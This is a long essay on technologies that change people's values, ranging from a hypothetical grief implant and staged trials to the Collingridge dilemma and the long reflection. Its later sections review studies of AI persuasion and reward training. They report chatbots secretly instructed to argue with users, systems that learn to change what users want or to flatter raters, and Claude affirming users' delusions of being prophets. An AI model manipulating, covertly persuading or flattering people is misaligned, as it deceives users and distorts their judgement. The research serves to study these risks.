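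Deferring to a later generation's approval would make sense only if the truth influenced what that generation came to believe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that adopting an implant that changes people's values is right or wrong. If it is right, later people have a 0.9 chance of approving. If it is wrong, the chance is still 0.8, because the implant makes people content. Learning that they will approve should then raise the probability that adoption is right from 0.5 to only 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If the chance that people would approve of a wrong adoption were only 0.3, the probability would rise to 0.75. So even someone who is sure that there are moral truths has to ask what produces the approval.

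Future generations might also miss the truth for other reasons. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes his view that the best possible future is probably a narrow target and that humanity may well fail to reach it.

If there are no moral truths, later generations cannot discover that the present generation was wrong about grief. They can still learn facts that the present generation didn't know, including what life with the implant is like, and it has good reason to listen to them about those facts. But if their values still differ once both agree on the facts, that difference gives the present generation no reason to think that the later values are better. Blackford's position is then the natural one, although present values may include respect for people who will disagree and a dislike of manipulating them.

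Nobody has settled whether moral truths exist. Carlsmith doubts that they do, but wants humanity to remain able to notice and respond to them if they do. This is a reason to make sure that some people go on living without the implant, because a society in which nobody has ever mourned would be badly placed to learn anything there is to learn about grief.

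## Small steps, trials and reversible adoption

A country that is unsure about the grief-dulling implant could let volunteers in one town use it for five years, or permit only the mild form at first, and then decide whether to go further. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something similar for people facing the biggest decisions of their lives.

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Someone taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl has no reason to prefer any of them, so there is nothing to calculate. At the other extreme are decisions like Edward VIII's to give up the British throne for the woman he loved. People *opt*, in her sense, when they make a choice that they know is irreversible and will change the core of their beliefs and desires.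 The life they turn down remains a standard by which they may judge the one they chose.

Converts, in her sense, feel that they have no real alternative, though they need not have been coerced. They typically come to see their old life as wrong or wicked. As an example of drifting, she cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people locked into a career or a marriage by a series of small decisions, without ever definitely deciding on it.

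She doubts that anyone can opt rationally, if that means choosing the best option, because people must choose by their present beliefs and desires and cannot know what will replace them. She leaves open whether they can opt reasonably. She recommends splitting the change, where possible, into steps that people can reverse, so that it is less abrupt and less final. A couple can live together before they marry. An academic with a job offer in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, and then perhaps spend a year there with her family. By the time the academic has to decide, the decision may no longer seem momentous.

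Ullmann-Margalit wrote about personal decisions and set aside those that statesmen make for other people. Her advice seems to suit societies even better in one respect, because a society can try something on a few of its members first.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a technology is equally likely to turn out well, which a society values at 10, or badly, which it values at −12. Refusing it is worth 0. Adopting it outright has an expected value of

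0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1,

so the society should refuse. Now suppose it can run a trial that costs 1, reveals which outcome it will get, and allows it to withdraw at no further cost. It will keep the technology if the outcome is good and withdraw if it is bad, which gives

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4.

The right to withdraw is worth 6 because it lets the society avoid a loss of 12 half the time. This is its *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

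But the trial may also change the people who judge it. If they no longer see the bad outcome as bad, nobody will withdraw, and by the original standard the trial yields

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) − 1 = −2.

That is worse than adopting the technology with no trial at all. The judges will not notice this. If they have come to value both outcomes at 10, they will think the trial was worth 9.

Between these extremes, let *q* be the chance that people will still recognise the bad outcome as bad and withdraw. The trial is then worth −2 + 6*q*, which is positive only if *q* is above one third. A trial can therefore be worth running even if it will probably change its judges' standards, but not if it is almost certain to. This calculation assumes that the original standard is the right one, and anyone who thinks the judges have learned something will dispute that.

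### When every step wins approval

Breaking a change into steps does not solve this problem if each step changes the people who decide on the next. Suppose a town is considering robots to look after elderly parents. The residents always think the best amount of robot care is one hour a day more than they are used to. They give that amount a score of 0 and take off one point for every hour above or below it. At the start they have no robot care, which scores −1, so they vote for one hour, which scores 0. A year later they are used to one hour, so it scores −1 and two hours score 0, and they vote for a second hour.

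After five such votes, the robots look after the parents for five hours a day. At the first vote, the townspeople would have scored five hours at −4, so they would have chosen none over five. Yet nobody ever voted for something they disliked. Unlike the country that went from the mild implant to the strong one, the town never had to take a step much bigger than the last.

This closely resembles drifting. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured making policy by small changes, accepted that they can add up to a large one. Ullmann-Margalit's academic avoids drifting because she knows that her term abroad may lead to emigration. Someone who insists that it is only a term may be deceiving herself. Similarly, a town that votes on "one more hour" each year is not addressing the larger question of where those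 added hours may lead.

The town could protect itself by also scoring each step by the standard of the first vote, and stopping before robot care became worse than no robot care. It would then stop at two hours. But this rule would prevent people from acting on what they learn. In the second year, they might discover that many parents prefer the robots because they hate being a burden on their children. That would be a good reason to go beyond two hours, and the first voters did not have it.

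People also come to love somebody or to appreciate music by changing their standards step by step, and it would be odd to call either a mistake because a younger self would have been surprised. In the notes to a later version of her paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy. She asks how anyone could judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf they would be judging.

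One way to tell learning from habit is to ask whether people could have gone in the opposite direction just as easily. A second town might start with five hours of robot care and cut it by an hour a year, and its people might approve of every cut. If both towns end up content, habit probably explains more of their approval than learning does. Learning is usually harder to reverse. For example, small steps alone would not persuade people who know what smoking does to the lungs that offering a guest a cigarette is good manners.

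### The Collingridge dilemma

A trial is most useful if it reveals a technology's effects while people can still easily give it up. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this rarely happens, a problem now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

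The dilemma means that a trial can be too short or too long. The table uses invented figures for the same technology as before, but now people may miss a bad outcome, and withdrawing harms them more as they come to depend on the technology.

| Length of trial | Chance of recognising a bad outcome | Cost of withdrawing | Value of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 3 | 0.7 |
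| 20 years | 0.9 | 10 | −1.1 |

Only the five-year trial is better than refusing, because a one-year trial usually ends before people notice the problem. After twenty years they have usually noticed it, but by then it is very hard to act on.

The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, quoted in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, add an ethical version. By the time people know a technology's implications, it may have changed the values they would use to judge those implications. In the table, this would lower the chance of recognising a bad outcome. If that chance fell from 0.6 to 0.3 at five years, the five-year trial would be worth −0.65, and no trial of any length would be better than refusing.

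Changed values also make it harder to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists what a society needs to control a risk, including technical competence, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government may keep its experts and legal powers and still be unable to withdraw a technology because too few voters see anything wrong with it.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted societies to keep several technologies available and to prefer those whose mistakes are easy to correct. He was wary of projects, such as nuclear power stations and large irrigation schemes, that take long to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. A society that relies on many small units can change some of them without changing the rest.

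He also described how a technology can create the demand that seems to justify it, which he called the *hedging circle*. Energy planners, afraid of shortages, forecast demand generously and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, so the forecast comes true. Something similar could happen with values. If a government expects people to want grief implants and trains surgeons instead of paying for mourning leave, people may well come to want them.

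Another response to the dilemma is to forecast better. *The Science Fiction Science Method* proposes investigating possible futures early, including which regulations people in the future would find most acceptable. This could reveal effects nobody had considered. But what future people find acceptable will depend partly on which regulations they grow up with, so a government cannot choose regulations on that basis alone.

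Some kinds of AI may have no distinct trial period. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise the harm only after much of it has happened. The paper also argues that the dilemma results from human decisions and institutions, not from a law of nature.

### Geoengineering as a collective experiment

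In September 2011, a group of British university scientists announced a plan to pump a few dozen litres of water through a hose to a balloon tethered a kilometre up. The water would come out as mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. There was a strong consensus that the test was not particularly risky. But it was part of a project on *geoengineering*, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming, and the project's long-term subject was spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The test became controversial, and the researchers called it off, citing concerns about intellectual property and how geoengineering would be governed.

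Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, uses the case to argue against the popular idea of regulating such research by thresholds. Several scientists had proposed that researchers could freely run experiments too small to affect the climate, while larger ones would need oversight or be banned. The balloon would have fallen below any sensible threshold, but people worried about what it might lead to. One of the project's own scientists objected that setting a threshold would undermine the attempt to think about distant consequences such as lock-in.

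Small experiments may also fail to answer the main question. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argue that nobody could test geoengineering without deploying it at full scale, because the climate's natural variations would hide the effects of anything smaller. Other researchers think they could detect the effects of a carefully designed smaller test, though a test at any scale would lack a second Earth as a control.

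Stilgoe concludes that research and deployment are parts of one social experiment. Under what he calls *collective experimentation*, people would examine an experiment's purposes as well as its direct risks, and scientists would not be the only ones defining and conducting it. This seems right for technologies that change values, since a trial of the grief implant would not only collect data but also train surgeons, create satisfied users and make the idea familiar. But wider participation does not determine when to stop, and participants' values may also change during the experiment. In focus groups that Stilgoe cites, members of the public worried that living in a permanent experiment would become part of the human condition, but people who grew up in one might not share that worry.

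### Written criteria, expiry dates and abstaining communities

A trial may change the values of the people judging it, so a society could try writing down beforehand what would count as failure. Chang discusses two people who bind their later selves in a similar way. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the sirens when their song drives him mad. Parfit's young Russian, who fears losing his socialist ideals, arranges to give away his future wealth under a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to do so. Ulysses knows that his later wishes will be irrational, whereas the Russian's may be as rational as his present ones. Chang reports Christine Korsgaard's objection that the Russian puts his wife in an impossible position, since she must wrong either his younger self or his older one.

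A regulator who enforced twenty-year-old criteria against a public that no longer believed in them would be in much the same position as the wife. It seems better to use the criteria to determine what people must look at before they decide, and to leave the decision to them. A law could require the government to publish how often people with implants visit the bereaved, along with the reasons opponents once gave for caring about this. Voters could still keep the implant. If this reminder raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of the trial in the first example would rise from −0.8 to 1.

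Criteria written before a trial work badly for effects that nobody foresaw. In van de Poel and Kudina's example of Google Glass, criteria about wearers' control over their own data would not have covered bystanders' complaints. A society should therefore be able to add criteria during a trial, but it should keep the old ones so that people can see what they have stopped caring about.

An expiry date helps when people regret a technology but never get round to withdrawing it. If permission lapses after ten years unless the legislature renews it, opponents no longer have to overcome inertia. An expiry date does much less when people have come to approve of the technology, since they will renew it. The date also has to arrive before people depend too heavily on the technology to withdraw it, or legislators will renew it even if they dislike it.

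Communities that abstain from a technology can provide the comparison that geoengineering lacks. They also include people who still hold the earlier values, and they preserve the skills everyone else would need to go back. A country would find it easier to give up the grief implant if people in some of its towns still knew how to hold a wake. The Amish do some of this for cars and mains electricity, though they don't intend to.

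The abstainers should not have the final say, because they have not lived with the technology and may condemn it out of ignorance. A society could ask both groups, and look most closely at any loss that the abstainers can see and the adopters cannot. Adults can volunteer to abstain, but their children have not volunteered, and it would be wrong to deny a child a valuable treatment to preserve a comparison. Some technologies, such as those that alter the stratosphere, affect everyone, so no one can abstain from them.

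### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed postponing irreversible steps on a much larger scale. In Ord's strategy, summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*, humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then enter a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best before committing itself to one. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord suggests this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

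The argument for a long period of reflection is based on option value. If humanity could survive for at least a million years, a thousand years of reflection would take up at most 0.1 per cent of that time. A mistake about what to do with the rest, such as filling other star systems with the wrong kind of society, could be impossible to correct.

Critics doubt that humanity could postpone these decisions. According to the EA Forum, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that making humanity safe would almost certainly require large irreversible choices about global government, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which are the choices the long reflection is supposed to inform. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad".

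Even if humanity did reach safety without such choices, the people reflecting would not keep the same values. A thousand years is about forty generations. If each passed on 95 per cent of its values unchanged, only about 13 per cent of the original values would survive. Supporters can answer that reflection is meant to change people's values. That is a good answer when the changes come from arguments and evidence, but new technologies would also change people's values, for reasons that might have nothing to do with the merits of those values.

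Some of those technologies might be used in the long reflection itself. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which humanity reflects "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". Greater intelligence could help people reason about value, but gaining it could also be a transformative experience. In that case, humanity would have made one of its largest choices before it began to reflect.

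Values would change too if all new technology were stopped for centuries. People who had never faced an urgent danger, or seen much change in their way of life, would probably care about different things from people who had. There may be no neutral conditions in which to work out what matters.

The proposal is more plausible if "irreversible" covers changes in people as well as changes in the world. A society might leave every other star untouched for a thousand years and still adopt a drug that made its members content with the first plan anyone suggested. They could stop taking the drug at any time, but they wouldn't want to. By this standard, society would first postpone technologies that weaken people's ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Most others could go ahead, which would make the reflection easier to live with and reduce the need for policing. People would still disagree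 about which technologies to postpone, since schools and printed books also change how people judge, and few who grew up with them would wish they had been postponed.

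## Evidence that AI changes what people believe and value

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so it is too late to postpone conversational AI until we know its effects on people's values. Researchers have begun to study those effects, but they have measured several different things under similar names.

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about the grief-dulling implant. The conversation may change her *opinion on an issue*, such as whether the government should pay for implants. It may also change the *values active during a decision*, so that when deciding whether to get one herself, she thinks more about her career and less about her late father than she otherwise would have. If years later she still thinks grief matters less, including when she considers other questions, her *lasting values* have changed. If most of the country comes to agree with her,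 the *values of a population* have changed too.

A change of one kind is weak evidence of the next, as the hosts who stopped offering cigarettes illustrate.

### Opinions on an issue

In an early study from 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model that favoured one side of a debate. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the participants' texts tended to favour the model's side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards.

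In text conversations, AI systems now persuade better than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Relative to a group that chatted about something non-political, participants' opinions moved by 4.7 points after talking to ordinary members of the public, 6.9 after talking to professional canvassers, 8.3 after talking to elite debaters, and about 13 or 14 after talking to AI systems.

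The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI in coaching sessions did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, so a change of opinion after such a conversation is poor evidence that someone has learned something.

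In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was too small to detect after about four and a half months. AI can also change people's factual beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

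### Why eight weeks of hints did less than one conversation

In most persuasion experiments, participants agree to discuss a topic the researchers picked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot inserts its arguments during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

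The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

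Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. They also counted how many people would have supported a payment of $1,500 a month in a referendum. Hidden argument shifted that share by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

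Part of the explanation is that the hidden arguments often never arrived. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten users in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who received a relevant argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those it reached:

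0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only about a fifth of 0.36, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The hidden arguments were also brief asides in discussions of something else. In a typical conversation, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Repeating them didn't seem to help. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received over twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

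Timing also made a difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the previous 24 hours, the hidden instructions had an effect of about 0.1. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the figure is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The 21 points would probably have shrunk too, but no one measured them again later.

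A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, users in the study rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. Their result is reassuring about hidden persuasion on a single issue over two months, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that consistently emphasises some considerations over others, whatever the subject.

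### The values active during a decision

Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots instructed not to persuade anyone. Their 200 American participants each read three real requests for advice. One writer had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but had a partner who liked their current city. Another had a sports scholarship and a stepfather who wanted him to study law. The third helped support his family and cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but had signed a lease two hours away. After each request, participants wrote their advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

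Participants encountered AI only at the second request. Before writing, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values. The chatbots were told not to advocate any and to help the participant think, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them".

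The questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describes people with various goals and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 to 6. Seven of the items used each time concerned personal values, such as success and independence, and ten concerned social ones, such as security, tradition and the welfare of others. The main measure amounts to

personal focus = average of the 7 personal items − average of the 10 social items.

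Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal items and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4. All four groups initially averaged higher on the social items, with mean scores between −0.29 and −0.47.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37), compared with the group that only read. Most of the change came from higher ratings of *self-enhancement*, the values of achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

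The shift did not last. Participants spent about six minutes advising on the third request without AI, then answered the questionnaire again. The differences from the comparison group were now between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

The experiment shows a change in active values but no sign of a change in lasting ones. The cause of the change is uncertain. Participants who talked to a chatbot typically spent almost four minutes longer on the second request than those who read the summary, and the extra thinking time may have contributed. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how much they changed, but their advice drew on the words and ideas of their own conversation.

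A shift that fades in minutes can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during those minutes. Suppose a man values staying in his city at 5.2 and moving away for a job at 5. If a chatbot briefly makes him care slightly more about success, he could accept the job. Ten years later, the life he chose may have changed his values greatly, even though the chatbot's direct effect on them was brief.

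### Effects that last for weeks

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring lasting values. The researchers made two versions of a chatbot, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

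In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would prevent something worse, and in the other half it would not do enough good to justify the harm. Someone who rejects the act in both halves is probably following a rule against harm, while someone who rejects it only in the second half is probably weighing consequences. The researchers used each person's pattern of answers to estimate how strongly they tended toward each approach.

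Right after the discussions, people who had used the rule-based chatbot leaned 0.90 standard deviations more towards rules than the other group, and 0.98 less towards consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so the effect outlasted the conversation. But people were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, and they may simply have remembered what they decided about each.

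The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to other questions. About two thirds of the 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots, while a comparison group judged them alone. All of them then considered 11 policies the chatbots had not argued about, including abortion rights and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and a statistical analysis linked this to lower support for ten of the policies. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no comparable effect. The first experiment found an effect that lasted, but participants in the second considered the policies in the same session. Neither experiment therefore shows an effect that both lasted and spread to new questions, as a lasting change in values would have to.

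*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) claims more than its measurements support. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts a person had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. Among the people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had first judged severely fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The average for acts they had first judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7.

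The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but ratings could also have moved that way without persuasion, because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. But a person who becomes more forgiving of one manager has changed their judgment of a single case, and may care about fairness as much as ever. The experiment therefore measures something closer to opinions on an issue than its title suggests.

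Interventions that don't involve AI can also cause changes that last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise that directly targeted people's values and had effects that were still detectable four weeks later.

### People who use AI every day

Longer studies of regular users have mostly measured how people feel about the AI and whom they want to talk to. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI system every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much each version of the AI behaved like someone seeking a friendship. On the first day, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points higher out of 100 for engagement than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting from the AI rose by about 2 points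 a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. The researchers detected no benefit to people's psychological or social health from the month of conversations.

People can therefore grow more attached to something while enjoying it less. Their wish to keep it would then be poor evidence that it had improved their lives, as with Pettigrew's unhappy parent.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Among those assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3, but neither changed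 much among those assigned impersonal topics.

This is a change in preference. Someone may value friendship as much as before and simply find a chatbot easier to reach at midnight. Still, friendships depend partly on people confiding in one another, so the preference could eventually affect how much they value friendship. Four weeks of self-reported choices aren't enough to tell whether it does.

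In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from AI over five days. Some of the chatbots used personal information or memories of earlier conversations. Several of the changes they observed, including how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation.

All these studies assigned people to use AI in a certain way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead used automated tools to examine 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for users who handed over their moral judgement, for instance by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers found no user who had visibly ended up with a value judgement that was not authentically their own.

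They warn that such cases may still exist, because they saw only single conversations. One of the signs they looked for was also regret, which a person whose values had thoroughly changed might not feel, just as Paul's vampires would not.

### From individuals to populations

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What it measured | Place on the scale | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with policies | Opinion | 5 to 10 months later |
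| Velez and colleagues | Support for basic income | Opinion | End of the eight weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on particular acts | Opinion on a moral issue | 2 weeks later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personal against social focus | Active values | One task later |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards rules or consequences | Between active and lasting values | 2 weeks later |
| Shi and colleagues | Whom to confide in | A preference, nearest to opinion | After 28 days |
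| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment to an AI system | Feelings about AI, outside the scale | After about 4 weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness to AI, seeking advice | Feelings about AI, outside the scale | After 5 days |
| Sharma and colleagues | Moral judgement handed to AI | Risk to values, not a measured change | Single conversations |

None of them measured the values of a population, which Tomašev and colleagues only simulated.

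The experiment on advice gives one reason to think that effects on individuals could add up across a population. All three companies' chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, towards personal focus, whereas shifts in random directions would largely cancel out. But the shift was brief, so the effect on a whole country would be tiny at any given moment. If one person in a hundred had just had such a conversation, and each had shifted by 0.4 points, the national average would move by 0.004 points.

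### Whether any of this is transformative

None of the changes these studies measured were deep enough to count as personally transformative. Lyu and colleagues found the change that comes closest, but a person who leans somewhat more towards rules two weeks after a conversation presumably still loves the same people and wants much the same life.

Averages could hide rare cases, however. If an AI system transformed one user in a thousand and didn't affect the rest, a trial with 200 people would probably miss it, and a much larger one might report an average effect close to zero. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe are possible examples. Users said they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude told them this was real. Coming to believe this would change a person's sense of who they are. But the conversations don't show whether these users already believed it or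 still did a month later.

The studies were also short. Lasting values usually change over years, and the longest study exposed people to AI for a few months. A slow loss that nobody notices, like declining privacy in offices with glass doors, would not show up in that time.

To detect whether AI changes people's values, researchers could ask a random group of people to use AI very little for several years, then compare their values with everyone else's. They would need to ask about matters that no participant had discussed with a chatbot, so that people couldn't repeat a remembered answer. The comparison would still miss any change that reached the low-use group through colleagues, teachers and friends who used AI every day.

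## Which of a person's changing values an AI system should serve

Many of the chatbots in these experiments changed people's opinions because researchers had instructed them to. Training can also lead an AI system to change people when no one has instructed it to. Developers often score a system's behavior with a number called a *reward* and adjust the system to earn higher rewards. If the reward depends on how satisfied people are, the system can increase it by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to provide.

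*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who asked for help would have been horrified.

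### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The usual model of training scores every action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues use several functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Each function also scores the AI's actions in the person's other states. Alice today, for example, has an opinion about how the assistant should treat a later Alice who has stopped worrying. If no course of action is best by every function, someone has to choose whose scores to use.

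In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later stops, he goes back to his former self.

| | Score for showing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times. Its total reward depends on which Bob does the scoring:

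| Whose scores count | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × (−100) = −300 |
| Bob at the time of each action | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 100 = 300 |

A system that uses Bob's scores at the start will not convert him. One that uses his scores at the time of each action will convert him, though this gives a higher score only from the third action onwards. One that uses his scores at the end will convert him even for a single action, because converting him scores 100 and leaving him as he is scores 10. Pettigrew's weighted average of the scores at the start and the end would favour converting him only if the scores at the end had a weight above 0.55.

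Like Pettigrew's average, the result of judging each action by Bob's scores at the time depends on Bob using the same scale before and after his conversion. If his scores as a conspiracy theorist were a tenth as large, this method would never favor converting him.

Serving a person's initial values can fix those values in place, even though it may seem safe. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and draw him back if he lost interest. It can also push people towards a life they will dislike. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that served only this ambition would get him to write poetry and keep him writing, however unhappy he became.

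Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. One uses the values the person would have come to hold without the AI, and another looks only one step ahead. Their most cautious proposal allows a course of action only if every self the person could become would think it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This resembles requiring approval both before and after the change, and in Bob's case it allows the system to do nothing at all. They find that every objective either risks influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical.

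They also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is moving, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would accept the nudge but object to converting Bob, and no rule based only on the scores can support both judgments. The difference must depend on something the scores leave out, such as whether the AI has misled the person.

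### What training rewards

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already determine, implicitly, which of a person's values a system serves. Some recommender systems are rewarded for clicks as they happen, which is close to using the person's values at the time of each action. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished responses, which is closer to using their values at the end of the interaction, so a response can score higher by flattering the rater or hiding information. Developers who learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them use the person's values at the start. Learning the preferences again later may not help, because by then the person may ask to stay as they are.

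These comparisons simplify how training works. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers now also use data generated from written principles, though human feedback is still central.

Having a system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow campaigns to change somebody's values, but the system can still favor misleading headlines, because they earn clicks immediately and the loss of trust comes later. That was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender to account for longer-term effects.

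An AI system may not learn to influence people even when it could gain by doing so. The best evidence from ordinary use is indirect. Among conversations with Claude that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible responses during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes scored a response with more potential for distortion above one with less.

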